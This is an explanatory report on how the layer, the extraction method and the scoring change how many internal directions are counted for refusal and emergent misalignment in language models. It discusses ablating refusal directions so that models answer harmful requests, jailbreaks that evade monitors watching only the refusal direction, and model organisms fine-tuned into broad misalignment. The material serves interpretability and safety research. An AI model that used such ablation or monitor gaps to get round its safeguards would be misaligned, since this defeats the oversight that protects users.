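# How Layer, Extraction Method and Scoring Change the Number of Directions Found for a Language Model Behavior

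## What it means to count the directions behind a behavior

A large language model turns text into long lists of numbers, transforms those lists many times, and then computes a probability for every possible next word or piece of a word. Interpretability researchers study the intermediate lists, called internal states, and have found that some behaviors correspond to simple geometric patterns in them. The simplest pattern is a direction in the space of internal states. The further a state lies along that direction, the more likely the behavior becomes. Researchers have reported directions for refusing harmful requests and for emergent misalignment, a broad kind of misbehavior that can appear after narrow training.

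The direction count is the number of directions that a stated procedure yields for a behavior. Different procedures yield different counts for the same behavior, so a count means very little without its procedure.

### The residual stream

A model first splits its input into tokens, which are words or fragments of words, and assigns each token a vector. A stack of layers then updates these vectors one layer after another. Wollschläger, Elstner and colleagues (2025), in *The Geometry of Refusal in Large Language Models*, write the update that one layer makes to one token's vector x in two steps:

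x̃ = x + Attn(x and the vectors of earlier tokens)

x_next = x̃ + MLP(x̃)

The first term, attention, brings in information from earlier in the text. The second is a small network that works on one token at a time. Both add their output to what is already there, so each token carries a running sum through the model, called the residual stream. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) introduced this view of the models. The residual stream has 1,536 coordinates in the 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model and 5,120 in the 14-billion-parameter one.

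In this report, an activation is the value of the residual stream at one layer and one token. A 50-token prompt in a 40-layer model has about 2,000 activations, so "the" activation for a prompt depends on the choice of layer and token.

Layers pass information to each other through this stream, and a single piece of information can use more than one direction. *Talking Heads*, a study of two language models, found that layers write features into small subspaces that later layers read. One such subspace in GPT-2 has three dimensions. Experiments are therefore needed to determine whether a given behavior needs one direction or several.

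### Finding a direction and testing it

The commonest way to find a direction is the difference of means. Collect activations on examples with the behavior and on examples without it, average each set, subtract, and scale the result to length one:

d = mean(x with the behavior) − mean(x without it),  r = d / ‖d‖

The number x·r, the dot product, is then the component of an activation along the direction. Two interventions test whether this component matters. Ablation removes it:

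x' = x − (x·r)r

Steering adds a multiple of the direction while the model generates text:

x' = x + αr

Suppose a residual stream has only two coordinates, and the average activation is (5, 6) on prompts that the model refuses and (2, 2) on prompts that it answers. The difference is (3, 4), and dividing it by its length, 5, gives r = (0.6, 0.8). A new prompt with activation (5, 5) has a component of 0.6 × 5 + 0.8 × 5 = 7 along r. Ablation moves the activation to (5 − 4.2, 5 − 5.6) = (0.8, −0.6), which has no component along r. Steering the average activation for answered prompts with α = 5 gives (2 + 3, 2 + 4) = (5, 6), the average for refused prompts.

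Ablating r from the two averages moves both to the same point, (0.32, −0.24). This point is some way from the harmless average, (2, 2), because ablation also removes the amount of r that harmless prompts normally have. Ablation therefore does not turn a refused prompt into an ordinary answered one. Since the two averages now coincide, running the same method again on these ablated activations gives a difference of zero. A difference of means can return only one direction for one pair of example sets at one layer and token. If two kinds of refusal were on opposite sides of the remaining axis, they would cancel in the average and the method would miss them.

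The strength α does not transfer between models either. In *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models*, Joad, Hawasly and colleagues (2026) needed α = 100 to make Gemma-2-9B refuse almost constantly, but only α = 2.5 for Llama-3-8B.

### One direction for refusal, and then more

Arditi, Obeso and colleagues (2024) made the starting claim in *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction*. They studied 13 open chat models with up to 72 billion parameters. For each model, they computed the difference in mean activations between harmful and harmless instructions at many layers and token positions, then kept the one candidate direction that did best on held-out prompts. Ablating that direction suppressed refusal of harmful requests, and adding it made the models refuse harmless ones.

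That strong result shows that one direction is enough to switch refusal on and off, but it doesn't rule out others. The selection step was designed to return one vector per model, and Arditi and colleagues described the work as an existence proof.

Wollschläger and colleagues soon searched for more directions by gradient descent and reported cones of them with up to five dimensions. According to *Minionese* (2026), a study of multilingual safety, Zhao and colleagues (2025) separated a harmfulness direction, read at the instruction, from a refusal direction, read at the tokens just after the instruction. Joad and colleagues computed a direction for each of 11 kinds of refusal and found them clearly distinct, but steering along any of them had much the same effect on the model's refusal rate.

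These findings contradict each other less than the titles suggest, because the groups studied different questions. One group asked what suffices for refusal, another measured how large a region of sufficient directions it could find, and the last compared the angles between averages from different prompts. Each result can look like "the number of directions for refusal".

### The measurement as a chain

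A direction count comes out of a sequence of steps, and at every step the experimenter has to choose something.

1. Choose contrasting examples. Joad and colleagues used 32 prompts per class. A difference of means picks up whatever separates the two sets on average, topic and phrasing included, so hate-speech requests and requests for things the model cannot do will generally give different arrows.

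2. Read activations at a layer and a token. The same group read Gemma-2-9B at layer 20, at the token just before the reply. For Llama-3-8B they used one layer and token for steering and another for ablation.

3. Extract candidate directions. Besides the difference of means there are linear probes (classifiers trained on activations, whose weights give a direction), gradient searches, and sparse autoencoders, which rewrite an activation as a sum of a few learned directions. *Perfect Detection, Failed Control* (2026) also takes directions straight from the model's output vocabulary, on the grounds that an opening word such as "Unfortunately" already gives away where the reply is going.

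4. Intervene. By common practice, experimenters ablate at every layer but steer at only one. The two tests differ in reach as well as in sign.

5. Score the outputs. The judge may be a list of stock phrases, a trained classifier or another language model. Wollschläger and colleagues used a fine-tuned judge to score harmful answers and phrase matching to score induced refusals, within the same study.

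6. Stop by a rule. Someone has to decide when so little signal or misbehavior remains that the search is over. The rule might be a classifier at chance, a fixed number of rounds, or a threshold on the judge's score.

The fourth step is needed because only an intervention can test whether the model uses the direction to produce the behavior. Even a probe that separates the two classes perfectly shows only that the information is present at that layer.

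The choice of erasure method can greatly change how many directions a researcher counts. *The Confidence Manifold* (2026) shows this for the correctness of a model's answers, which is a concept rather than a behavior. The study applied two erasure methods to the same five models and measured how well a classifier could still recover correctness, using AUC, where 0.5 is chance and 1.0 is perfect. RLACE learns the projection that removes as much of the signal as possible. After it removed one direction, the AUC fell to between 0.48 and 0.51. INLP fits a classifier, removes its direction, then repeats with a new classifier. After 32 rounds, the AUC was still between 0.58 and 0.75. A researcher who counts directions until the classifier fails would report one with RLACE and more than 32 with INLP.

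Jin, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *Iterative Erasure Count Is Not an Affine-Invariant Concept Dimension*, conclude that the count produced by repeated erasure is defined partly by the probe, the measure of distance, the numerical tolerance and the stopping rule. *Representation Measurements Under Function-Preserving Reparameterizations* (2026) lists several quantities that are called "dimension" in work on language models, including the dimension of a curved surface through the data and the rank of the data's covariance, and notes that they need not agree.

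### Emergent misalignment and model organisms

Refusal is convenient to study because chat models already do it, whereas emergent misalignment has to be produced first. In *Training large language models on narrow tasks can lead to broad misalignment*, Betley, Warncke and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned GPT-4o on 6,000 coding tasks in which every answer contained a security flaw. The resulting model wrote insecure code more than 80% of the time on held-out tasks. It also gave misaligned answers to selected questions unrelated to code 20% of the time, such as saying that AIs should enslave humans, while the original GPT-4o gave none. The rate rose to about 50% with the newer GPT-4.1.

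A model organism is a model that researchers deliberately train to misbehave so they can study the misbehavior. In the talk *Alignment Stress-Testing at Anthropic*, Evan Hubinger compares the practice to studying a disease in mice. For emergent misalignment, researchers usually make model organisms by training on small datasets of bad medical advice, risky financial advice or reckless sports tips.

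Even the amount of misbehavior in an organism depends on the scoring. *Do Emergent Misalignment Models Share a Circuit?* (2026) tested one organism of each of these three kinds. When the models wrote their own answers, between 27% and 35% were misaligned. The study also tested whether fine-tuning had raised the probability of a misaligned answer relative to an aligned one, using 50 fixed pairs of answers. It had in at least 49 of the 50 pairs for every organism, though the pairs came from the medical organism's own outputs, which probably raised the count. An experimenter who removes directions until the misbehavior is gone therefore starts with very different amounts of misbehavior under these two scores.

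Model organisms also bring a problem that refusal mostly avoids. *How to train your model organism* (2026) cites a finding from the same year that interpretability results depend strongly and unpredictably on the recipe used to train the organism. *An Emergent Mirage* (2026) gives an example of this kind of fragility. A handful of aligned examples seemed to cure the misalignment almost at once, mostly because of differences in response length. When lengths were matched, the models could again go through repeated cycles of misalignment and realignment. A direction count from a single organism may therefore reflect its training data more than the phenomenon being studied.

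### What hangs on the number

Developers would like to use directions to monitor models and to edit them. A monitor reads activations while the model runs and raises an alarm when the component along some direction passes a threshold. An edit removes directions so that the behavior stops. Both can fail if the behavior involves more directions than the developer assumed.

Zhao and colleagues found that some jailbreaks (prompts written to get around a model's safeguards) suppress the refusal while the model's internal state still marks the request as harmful. A monitor that watches only the refusal direction could easily miss these jailbreaks, but one that watches the harmfulness direction might catch them.

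An edit that ablates one direction can leave part of a behavior in place. When Joad and colleagues ablated the direction for safety refusals, those refusals collapsed, but the models still refused roughly 30% to 50% of requests that were incomplete, unanswerable or beyond their abilities. If refusal had been the misbehavior to remove, much of it would have survived an edit that looked successful on safety prompts. *Geometric structure of emergent misalignment* describes a method that ablates misalignment directions during training and cuts emergent misalignment tenfold, but some of it remains.

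Removing more directions to be safe also harms the model, and even one can do visible damage. Wollschläger and colleagues tested Gemma 2 9B on TruthfulQA, which measures whether models repeat common falsehoods. The model scored 61.1 untouched, 52.8 after ablation of the difference-of-means direction, and 56.7 after ablation of a direction they had optimized to spare harmless behavior. Each edit removed one direction, but the first lowered the score by nearly twice as much as the second.

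The risk of damaging the model grows with the number of directions removed. Repeated erasure can return dozens or hundreds of directions for a single attribute, and *Function Lives Where Variance Doesn't* (2026) found that every model it tested, up to 7 billion parameters, needed 70–90% of its width to keep its behavior within 5% of normal. A developer can't limit the damage by sparing the directions along which activations vary most, because in the same study the eight highest-variance directions moved the output only about a fifth as much as eight random ones.

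## Why repeated erasure does not measure a fixed dimension

Counts in the dozens or hundreds come from repeated erasure with INLP, short for iterative null-space projection. Ravfogel, Elazar and colleagues (2020), in *Null It Out*, introduced it to strip protected attributes such as gender from text representations. It repeats three steps:

1. Fit a linear classifier that predicts the label from the activations, and take its weight vector w.
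2. Remove that direction from every activation: x' = x − (x·w)w / ‖w‖².
3. Fit a new classifier to what is left.

Step 2 moves every activation into the null space of w, which is the set of vectors whose dot product with w is zero. The rounds end when a new classifier does no better than guessing the most common label. Ravfogel and colleagues then call the label linearly guarded. The erasure count is the number of completed rounds.

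On a set of word vectors, 35 rounds of erasure cut a classifier's accuracy at separating male-associated from female-associated words from 100% to 49.3%. A small nonlinear network still recovered the gender 85% of the time, so the erasure worked only against linear classifiers. For short biographies, the researchers used 100, 150 or 300 classifiers, depending on how they turned the text into vectors. They set these numbers in advance, yet they also wrote that the gender subspace "is actually spanned by dozens to hundreds of orthogonal directions". Running the procedure for many rounds doesn't establish that claim about the representation.

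In *Interpreting Physics in Video World Models*, Joseph, Garrido and colleagues (2026) relied more heavily on the same inference. They ran repeated erasure on models that encode video and took the number of probes as the dimensionality of a physical variable. They reported roughly 20 dimensions for whether a clip is physically possible and 40–50 for the heading of a moving ball, both measured about a third of the way through the models. For the heading, however, an appendix table gives 136 dimensions at layer 8 of one model, and a steering experiment at the same layer had only 25 usable probes.

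Some of that spread comes from how dimensions were counted. Each heading probe has two outputs, so the table counts two dimensions per probe. The steering experiment trained on only 240 videos. The stopping rule also varied, with a threshold of R² below 0.3 for the plotted counts and 0.1 in the written protocol. (R² is the share of the target's variance that a probe predicts.) *Causal Physics Steering in Video World Models via Concept Activation Vectors* (2026) also used successive orthogonal probes and estimated about two or three dominant directions for the possible-or-impossible judgment.

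### Five quantities under one name

A more consistent protocol would reduce these disagreements. Jin and colleagues argue that the count would still not be a dimension, because at least five quantities are called "dimension" and their values can differ.

- The generating dimension is the number of hidden variables in the rule that produces the label.
- The sufficient linear dimension is the smallest number of linear readings of an activation that capture everything the activation reveals about the label.
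- The cross-covariance rank is the number of independent directions along which the average activation shifts with the label. Two classes have only one difference between their means, so for a two-class label this rank is at most one.
- The guarding rank is the smallest rank of a linear edit that stops a stated class of classifiers from recovering the label.
- The erasure count is the number of rounds a particular procedure completes before its stopping rule fires.

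The generating and sufficient dimensions require assumptions about how the data arose, so nobody can read them directly from a trained model. The guarding rank depends on which classifiers the edit must defeat, and the erasure count depends on every choice in the procedure. When a round removes several directions, Jin and colleagues also report the rank of the accumulated edit, which can differ from the number of rounds.

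### A one-dimensional concept with a count of two

Their central example needs only two random numbers. Let S and N be independent standard normal variables, and let the label be the sign of S. The experimenter observes two features:

X = (S + aN, N)

The number a sets how much of the noise N the first feature contains. Subtracting a times the second feature from the first recovers S. The two features together therefore carry the same information for every value of a, and linear classifiers can use them to predict the label equally well in each case.

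At a = 0 the features are (S, N). A least-squares probe puts all its weight on the first feature. Removing that direction leaves only N, so the procedure stops after one round.

At a = 1 the features are (S + N, N), and their covariance matrix is

Σ = [[2, 1], [1, 1]].

The covariance of the features with the label is (c, 0), where c = √(2/π) ≈ 0.798. Least squares gives the weights

w = Σ⁻¹(c, 0) = c(1, −1).

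This makes sense because the first feature minus the second is exactly S. The probe has an R² of c² ≈ 0.637, the same as at a = 0.

Now remove the direction (1, −1). What remains is the component along (1, 1)/√2, which equals (S + 2N)/√2 and still contains S. Its covariance with the label is 0.798/√2 ≈ 0.564 and its variance is (1 + 4)/2 = 2.5, so a second probe has

R² = 0.564² / 2.5 ≈ 0.127.

Removing the second direction leaves no directions in the two-dimensional space, so the count is two even though the label depends on only one variable. Jin and colleagues prove that this happens for every nonzero a and every finite strength of ridge penalty, a common penalty on large weights.

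The direction that best reads a variable can differ from the direction along which the variable moves the activation. In an example with two features, where the first is the variable S plus noise N and the second is N alone, raising S by one unit moves the features by (1, 0). The probe's weights are (1, −1) because subtracting the second feature from the first cancels the noise. Removing the direction (1, −1) subtracts S/2 from the first feature and adds S/2 to the second. Both features then equal S/2 + N, so a new probe can still pick up S, and all of the noise remains.

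The difference of means gives the right direction to ablate in one step. At a = 1, the average features are (0.798, 0) for positive labels and (−0.798, 0) for negative ones, so their difference is (1.596, 0), which normalizes to r = (1, 0). Ablating r leaves (0, N), where N is independent of the label.

The difference of means does not reliably measure the dimension either, since it never returns more than one direction for a two-class label and can return none. Suppose the features are (S, N) and the label is now the sign of S·N, which is positive when the two numbers have the same sign. Both class means are zero, so neither a difference of means nor a least-squares probe finds a direction. Yet the label depends on both variables, and deleting either one makes the other useless for predicting it.

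| Quantity | Label sign(S), features (S, N) | Label sign(S), features (S + N, N) | Label sign(S·N), features (S, N) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Generating dimension | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| Sufficient linear dimension | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| Cross-covariance rank | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Guarding rank, for full independence | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Erasure count, least-squares probe | 1 | 2 | 0 |

### Two outputs and finite samples

The video study's heading probes predicted the sine and cosine of the angle, and each round removed every direction the probe used. Jin and colleagues prove a matching result for a target that is also a pair of numbers. Let S and N each be a pair of independent normal variables, let the target be S, and let the four features again be S + aN and N. At a = 0, one round removes two directions and finishes. For any other a, the procedure takes two rounds and removes all four directions. The sufficient dimension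 and the guarding rank are two in both cases.

Removing one direction at a time can inflate the count further. In an eight-dimensional space with a target that depends on two variables, the count was two in the original coordinates. Stretching the space by different amounts along different axes raised the count to eight, the whole space, for all 50 random orientations at every strength tested.

These results assume unlimited data and exact arithmetic. To test a realistic procedure, Jin and colleagues generated 4,000 random angles, mixed their sines and cosines with noise as before, and followed the video study's published method. A round counted if the probe reached an R² of at least 0.1 on held-out data with an average angular error of at most 80°. All 20 runs stopped after one round at a = 0, while at a = 1 all 20 went further, averaging 5.75 rounds, with two still continuing when they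 reached the cap of eight.

Counting two dimensions per round, as the video study did, would give an average of 11.5 dimensions in a four-dimensional space. The procedure can apparently remove the same directions more than once. During fitting, the data no longer affect the probe's weights along directions that earlier rounds removed, so what remains of its random starting weights probably skews the next removal.

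Small samples also add noise. With 500 examples and a = 0, where one round is correct, 9 of the 20 runs accepted a second round. With 1,000 examples and a = 1, only 15 of the 20 runs accepted a second round.

### When a change of coordinates leaves the count alone

Changing a amounts to changing coordinates. Jin and colleagues cite a proof that, for a broad family of models and under certain conditions, training determines a representation only up to an invertible linear map. Two equally good models could therefore hold the same information in coordinates related by a shear or a stretch, and repeated erasure could find different numbers of directions in them.

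In each round, INLP keeps only what is perpendicular to w, so its result depends on which directions count as perpendicular. Shears and uneven stretches change this, but rotations don't, because they preserve lengths and angles.

The remedy is to state the geometry and carry it along. Let a positive-definite matrix G measure the lengths and angles of probe weights, and scale each weight vector u so that u·Gu = 1. The removal step becomes

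x' = x − (x·u)Gu.

Ordinary INLP uses the identity matrix for G. If the coordinates change from X to Z = XA, G must become AᵀGA, and the probe must be transformed to match, including any penalty on its weights and any rule for breaking ties. Jin and colleagues prove that each round in one coordinate system then corresponds exactly to the same round in the other, with the same scores, edit rank and stopping count.

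The covariance Σ of the original activations is one matrix that transforms correctly. In the example with a = 1, if u = (1, −1), then Σu = (1, 0) and u·Σu = 1, so the removal step subtracts S from the first feature and leaves (N, N). The count is one, as it was at a = 0. In the eight-dimensional test, the covariance version gave a count of two every time.

Any fixed matrix other than the covariance would also give a consistent count if it were transformed in the same way, though the count might be different. Consistency therefore doesn't show that the covariance is the true geometry of a concept. In practice, analysts often stabilize a covariance estimate by pulling it toward the identity matrix, which generally removes the guarantee of a consistent count.

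The effect also appears in real features. Jin and colleagues tried to erase information about whether a hand was touching an object from a video model's activations for photographs of hands. Before any removal, a classifier's AUC was 0.822 in both the original and the stretched coordinates. After ten removals, new classifiers averaged 0.665 in the original coordinates and 0.776 in the stretched ones. More information remained in the stretched coordinates in all 25 comparisons. Rotating the coordinates, which was tested with 20 rotations, gave almost exactly the original results.

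### What closed-form erasure guarantees

Repeated rounds of erasure are unnecessary for stopping linear classifiers. Belrose et al. (2023) proved in *LEACE* that a label is linearly guarded if and only if every class has the same mean activation, or equivalently, no coordinate of the activation covaries with the label. Their definition of guarding covers every linear predictor and every loss function that is convex in the prediction, including those used in least squares and logistic regression.

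LEACE stands for least-squares concept erasure. It equalizes the class means with the smallest possible average squared change to the activations, and it has an explicit formula:

x' = x − W⁺PW(x − μ)

Here μ is the mean activation. The matrix W rescales the activations so that they vary equally in all directions, P projects onto the directions that covary with the label, and W⁺ undoes the rescaling.

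For the features (S + N, N), the LEACE formula gives (N, N), the same edit as the covariance version of INLP. The average squared change is 1, the variance of S. Ablating the difference of means gives (0, N), an average squared change of 2. Two rounds of ordinary INLP delete both features, an average squared change of 3. All of these edits guard the label, but the LEACE edit changes the features least.

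The gap between the number of directions repeated erasure removes and the number needed can be much wider in a language model. Belrose and colleagues erased part-of-speech information, with 18 possible tags, from BERT. Eighteen class means can differ along at most 17 directions, and LEACE reduced the rank of the activations by 17. Twenty rounds of INLP, the repeated erasure method, reduced it by 360, and a classifier could still predict the tags better than chance. The layer where the information appears to matter most also depends on the method, since INLP damaged BERT's word predictions most at layer 6 and LEACE at layer 11.

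Haghighatkhah, Fokkens and colleagues (2022) had already found in *Better Hit the Nail on the Head than Beat around the Bush* that a single projection along the difference of means guarded gender about as well as 35 rounds of INLP. Most of INLP's effects came after it had achieved guarding, so a count of all 35 rounds consists largely of removals that the guarding didn't need.

LEACE cannot determine how many dimensions a behavior has. *Erasing the Wrong Thing* (2026) notes that LEACE removes at most one direction for a two-class label. The count would therefore be one whether the label marked refusal, honesty or the color of a car.

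Its guarantee also doesn't cover nonlinear classifiers, and *Erasing the Wrong Thing* adds that a linear score can still have an AUC above 0.5 when the class means are equal. Suppose that after an edit every example of one class scores 0, while three quarters of the other class score 1 and the rest score −3. Both means are zero, so logistic regression gives the score a weight of zero. Yet a random member of the second class outscores a random member of the first 75% of the time, so the AUC is 0.75. Erasing directions until the means are equal can therefore give a different count from erasing until the AUC falls to 0.5, even on the same data.

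### When the probe removes something else

The probes discussed so far at least used the right variable, but *Probing Classifiers Are Unreliable for Concept Removal and Detection* (Kumar, Tan and Sharma, 2022) showed that probes often don't. The paper proved that even when a concept's features are separate from another task's and predict the concept's label perfectly, a probe may still give weight to the other task's features. Training favors a wide margin between the classes, and using the other task's features widens that margin if they happen to separate the hardest examples.

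Removing such a probe's direction damages the other task. To measure the damage, the group trained classifiers that did not use the unwanted concept, so a correct removal would have left them unchanged. One classifier detected number words in a sentence, and the unwanted concept was the sentence's length. Over repeated rounds of INLP, the classifier's accuracy fell to 50%, no better than guessing. Stopping early could leave the classifier dependent on sentence length, which it had not used before. In one setting, by the time accuracy began to drop, changing the sentence length shifted the classifier's predicted probability by about 25 percentage points.

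Late rounds of erasure can therefore add directions that represent something other than the behavior. A refusal probe trained on harmful and harmless requests could pick up topic or phrasing in the same way, and each direction for topic or phrasing would raise the count for refusal.

Errors in estimating a direction can push the count either way. Jin and colleagues built a concept that occupies exactly one of 1,024 coordinates, estimated its direction from a sample by difference of means, and ablated it. They then trained a new classifier on fresh data. Its AUC was 0.881 when the direction had been estimated from 100 examples and 0.572 when it had been estimated from 8,000, compared with 0.499 when the true direction was removed. A second probe may therefore succeed only because the first direction was estimated slightly wrong. Language models are exposed to this error because their activations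 often have thousands of coordinates, and their refusal directions are sometimes estimated from as few as 32 prompts per class.

Testing on the same data has the opposite effect. Johansson (2024), in *What Happens to a Dataset Transformed by a Projection-based Concept Removal Method?*, examined the case where a researcher uses a whole dataset to find the direction and then cross-validates a classifier on the edited data. Ablating the difference of means makes the two class averages coincide. Holding out one example then moves the average of its own class slightly away from it, so a classifier that picks the nearest average gets that example wrong. In Johansson's experiments with INLP, accuracy fell well below chance within a few rounds.

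The label information remained, since a procedure that groups dissimilar examples together could often recover the labels perfectly. A researcher who stopped erasing when the classifier failed would therefore stop too early. Johansson's remedy is to reserve separate data for finding the direction.

### How far the objection reaches

The jump from one to two can be too small to matter. After the first removal in the two-variable example, the remaining signal is

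R² = (2/π) · a² / (a² + (1 + a²)²).

It peaks at 0.127 when a = 1 and falls to 0.033 at a = 0.25. A rule that stops below 0.1 returns a count of two only when a is between about 0.57 and 1.74, and one otherwise. The runs with random angles behaved similarly, and all 20 runs at a = 0.25 stopped after one round. A practical threshold can hide the coordinate dependence, but the count then depends on the threshold.

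The evidence from Jin and colleagues also comes from constructed data and image features. It shows that the count can change with the coordinates, but not how far off any published count for a language model is. That error depends partly on how much probe directions differ from mean differences in real activations, which the next section covers.

The objection also doesn't apply to interventions in a model's own coordinates. Joseph and colleagues steered the heading at layer 8 and read the result with a separate probe trained on other videos. Without steering, the reading was 82.9° from the target on average. Steering with one to five probes left the error above 50°, while 20 probes reduced it to 11.9°. Jin and colleagues accept this as evidence about that subspace of that model. The result doesn't show whether a smaller, better-chosen set of directions could do as well, as one edit did in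 the two-variable example.

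## How means, probes and optimized subspaces give different counts

Researchers can get several directions without repeated erasure by averaging activations topic by topic, decomposing the differences between activations, or searching by gradient descent. These methods are all dense, meaning a direction may use every coordinate of the residual stream. Each method has its own limit on the number of directions, often because of a setting the researcher chose.

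### Methods that return one direction per label

Difference of means and linear probes each return one direction per pair of labeled groups. A probe's direction is its weight vector, which *Contextual Linear Activation Steering of Language Models* (2026) describes as perpendicular to the boundary between the two classes.

Some methods compute many directions, but researchers keep only the first. *Efficient and accurate steering of Large Language Models through attention-guided feature learning* (Davarmanesh, Wilson and Radhakrishnan, 2026) compares five ways to extract a concept: difference of means, linear regression, logistic regression, principal component analysis (which ranks perpendicular directions by how much the data vary along them) and a kernel method called the recursive feature machine. The last two produce a ranked list of directions, but the researchers use only the top one,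 so all five methods give a count of one for every concept.

A researcher needs more labels to get more directions from means or probes, such as the 11 kinds of refusal that Joad and colleagues used. Directions from different labels can still overlap, so the researcher then needs to measure how many dimensions they effectively span.

### Decomposing a set of differences

The usual tool for this is singular value decomposition, applied to a matrix with one difference vector in each row. It returns perpendicular directions, each with a singular value σ, where σ² is how much of the rows' total squared length lies along that direction. With real data almost no singular value is exactly zero, so the researcher has to decide which ones are large enough to count.

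There are several ways to get a number of directions from a matrix's singular values, σ. The ordinary rank is the number of nonzero singular values. *The Hidden Dimensions of LLM Alignment* (Pan, Liu and colleagues, 2025) uses an effective rank, the smallest number of directions whose σ² values add up to at least a chosen percentage of the sum of all σ². *Refusal geometry reflects refusal training* (Labunets, 2026) uses the stable rank, which is that sum divided by the largest σ².

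If a matrix has singular values of 10, 3 and 1, their squares are 100, 9 and 1, which add up to 110. The ordinary rank is 3 and the stable rank is 1.1. The effective rank is 1 at a threshold of 90%, 2 at 95% and 3 at 99.5%.

Labunets decomposes a matrix in which each row is one harmful prompt's activation minus the average harmless activation. The average of these rows is the difference of means, so the decomposition keeps the variation between prompts that averaging removes. The count also depends on whether the researcher subtracts the average row first. If every harmful prompt moved the activation by the same vector, the matrix would have rank one before this subtraction and rank zero after it.

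Labunets attributes the low rank of refusal to the way refusals begin. A table with one row for each training example, marking the first token of the refusal, has a stable rank of 1 divided by the share of the most common token. The stable rank is 1 if all refusals open with the same token, at most 1.67 if at least 60% do, and 4 if they are split evenly among four first tokens.

In OLMo-2 1B, a small open model, more varied openings in the training examples were associated with higher stable ranks in the activation changes that training produces. They also made ablating the difference-of-means direction less effective. This evidence comes from one model, but it suggests that the number of directions found for refusal depends partly on how the developer worded the training examples.

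Pan and colleagues decompose a different matrix, which describes how safety fine-tuning changed the activations of Llama 3.1 8B. To get this matrix, they fit the best linear map from the activations before fine-tuning to those after it, then subtract the identity map. With supervised fine-tuning, the effective rank was 1 throughout the first ten layers, peaked around layer 20 and returned to 1 at the last layer. With preference optimization, which trains on pairs of better and worse answers, the effective rank was still rising at the last layer.

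This method can only find directions that fine-tuning added or strengthened, so it would miss an existing ability to recognize toxic content that fine-tuning left unchanged. Some of the smaller directions respond to how a request is framed. The second direction at layer 14, for example, responded to words such as "imagine", "fictional" and "hypothetical". Whether such a direction belongs in a count for refusal depends on how broadly the researcher defines refusal.

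Pan and colleagues also compared these directions with a refusal probe using the cosine, which is 1 for vectors that point the same way and 0 for perpendicular ones. The probe's cosine with each of the first 100 directions was close to zero, although in many layers the best of these directions predicted refusal almost as well as the probe did. Pan and colleagues infer that the probe combines several safety directions.

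That may be right, but the cosines don't show whether it is. A probe with a cosine of 0.1 to each of 100 perpendicular directions would lie entirely in the space they span, because 100 × 0.1² = 1, while a probe with a cosine of 0.01 to each would lie almost entirely outside it. The sum of the squared cosines would distinguish these cases.

A decomposition also can't find more dimensions than the number of vectors it is given. *Omni-Safety under Cross-Modality Conflict* (2026) decomposed seven refusal vectors, one for each type of input, such as text, images, or text with video, so it could have found at most seven dimensions. The first component accounted for about 80% of the variance, and the study concluded that the vectors lie in a two-dimensional space, with one direction for refusal and one for the type of input.

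### One component from the means, six directions from the probes

Means and probes can give very different results on the same activations. In *Decomposing and Steering Functional Metacognition in Large Language Models*, Li, Bai and colleagues (2026) gave five models the same questions under contrasting framings. In one contrast, they told the model either that its answer would be scored or that a friend was asking casually. Five more contrasts varied the model's supposed ability, the stakes, the effort requested, the audience and how open-ended the task was. For each contrast, they computed a difference of means and trained a probe.

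In a principal component analysis of the six mean differences, the first component explained between 68% and 97% of the variance, depending on the model. The six probe directions were nearly perpendicular, with cosines averaging about 0.05 and none above 0.25 in absolute value. A researcher could therefore report roughly one dimension from the means and six from the probes.

Li and colleagues think the gap arises because a shared signal that the prompt has been modified dominates the means, while the probes learn what is specific to each contrast. If so, the probes must be far from the mean differences. The squared cosines between six perpendicular directions and one shared axis add up to at most 1, so if all six were equally close to the axis, each would be at least 66° from it. Ablating a probe direction at that angle would leave at least five sixths of the squared distance between the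 class means. A second probe could then easily succeed, which is how repeated erasure inflates its count.

There are two reasons to doubt this explanation. Both prompts in a pair carry a framing sentence, so a signal that merely marks modified prompts should mostly cancel when one average is subtracted from the other. A large first component can also arise without a shared signal. For example, if six differences were perpendicular, one of length 10 and five of length 1, the first component would contain about 95% of the variance. Scaling all six to the same length before the analysis would remove this effect.

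The evidence for six separate dimensions is also weak. In a space of 1,000 coordinates, the cosine between two random directions averages only about 0.025 in absolute value, so even probes fitted to noise would be expected to be nearly perpendicular. In Llama-4-Scout, the probe for audience was right only 43% of the time, which is worse than guessing, yet its direction was as close to perpendicular to the others as the rest were. A count of near-perpendicular probes can therefore include probes that have learned nothing about their labels.

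That 43% is very uncertain. It comes from the layer-by-layer results for Llama-4-Scout, where every probe accuracy is a multiple of one seventh. This suggests a test set of only seven prompts, although Li and colleagues describe 400 examples per contrast.

### Averaging within groups of prompts

A researcher with only one label can still get several directions by splitting the harmful prompts into groups and averaging each group's activations. *SOM Directions are Better than One* (Piras, Mura and colleagues, 2025) uses a self-organizing map, a grid of points that spreads out among the activations. The procedure picks an activation at random, finds the nearest point, and moves that point and its grid neighbors slightly toward the activation. After many repetitions, each point sits near the average of a local group. Subtracting the average harmless activation from each point gives one direction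 per point.

Piras and colleagues prove that a map with a single point settles near the average of all the harmful activations, so the difference of means is a special case of their method. They chose a four-by-four grid, which always produces 16 candidate directions. They also chose in advance how many of these to ablate, between two and seven, and then searched for the combination of that size that suppressed refusal best according to a judge.

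Directions found this way can also reflect the topic of a prompt. Suppose harmful prompts about two topics have average activations of (4, 3) and (4, −3), while harmless prompts on the same topics average (0, 3) and (0, −3). The first coordinate tracks harmfulness and the second tracks topic. The overall harmless average is (0, 0), so subtracting it from each harmful average gives two directions, (4, 3) and (4, −3). Subtracting the harmless average for the same topic instead gives (4, 0) both times, which is one direction.

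Piras and colleagues subtract a single average of the harmless activations because they found these more uniform than the harmful ones. This reduces the problem, but some of their directions could still separate kinds of harmful request that the model refuses in the same way.

### How a refusal cone is defined and trained

Experimenters use means, probes and decompositions to find directions in recorded activations, then test whether those directions affect behavior. Wollschläger and colleagues make this test part of the search. They start with a random direction and adjust it by gradient descent so that adding more of it makes refusal steadily more likely, and ablating it makes the model answer harmful requests without changing its behavior on harmless ones.

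Wollschläger and colleagues generated the target outputs for their search by adding or ablating the difference-of-means direction. The optimized directions are therefore trained to reproduce that direction's effects. The researchers acknowledge that using the same targets for every direction may hide mechanisms that are fully distinct.

To go beyond one direction, they look for a cone. A cone of dimension N consists of every direction of the form

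r = λ₁b₁ + λ₂b₂ + … + λ_N b_N, with no λ below zero,

where the b's are perpendicular vectors of length one. In two dimensions this is a quarter of a plane. Negative coefficients are excluded because they would make a direction work against refusal.

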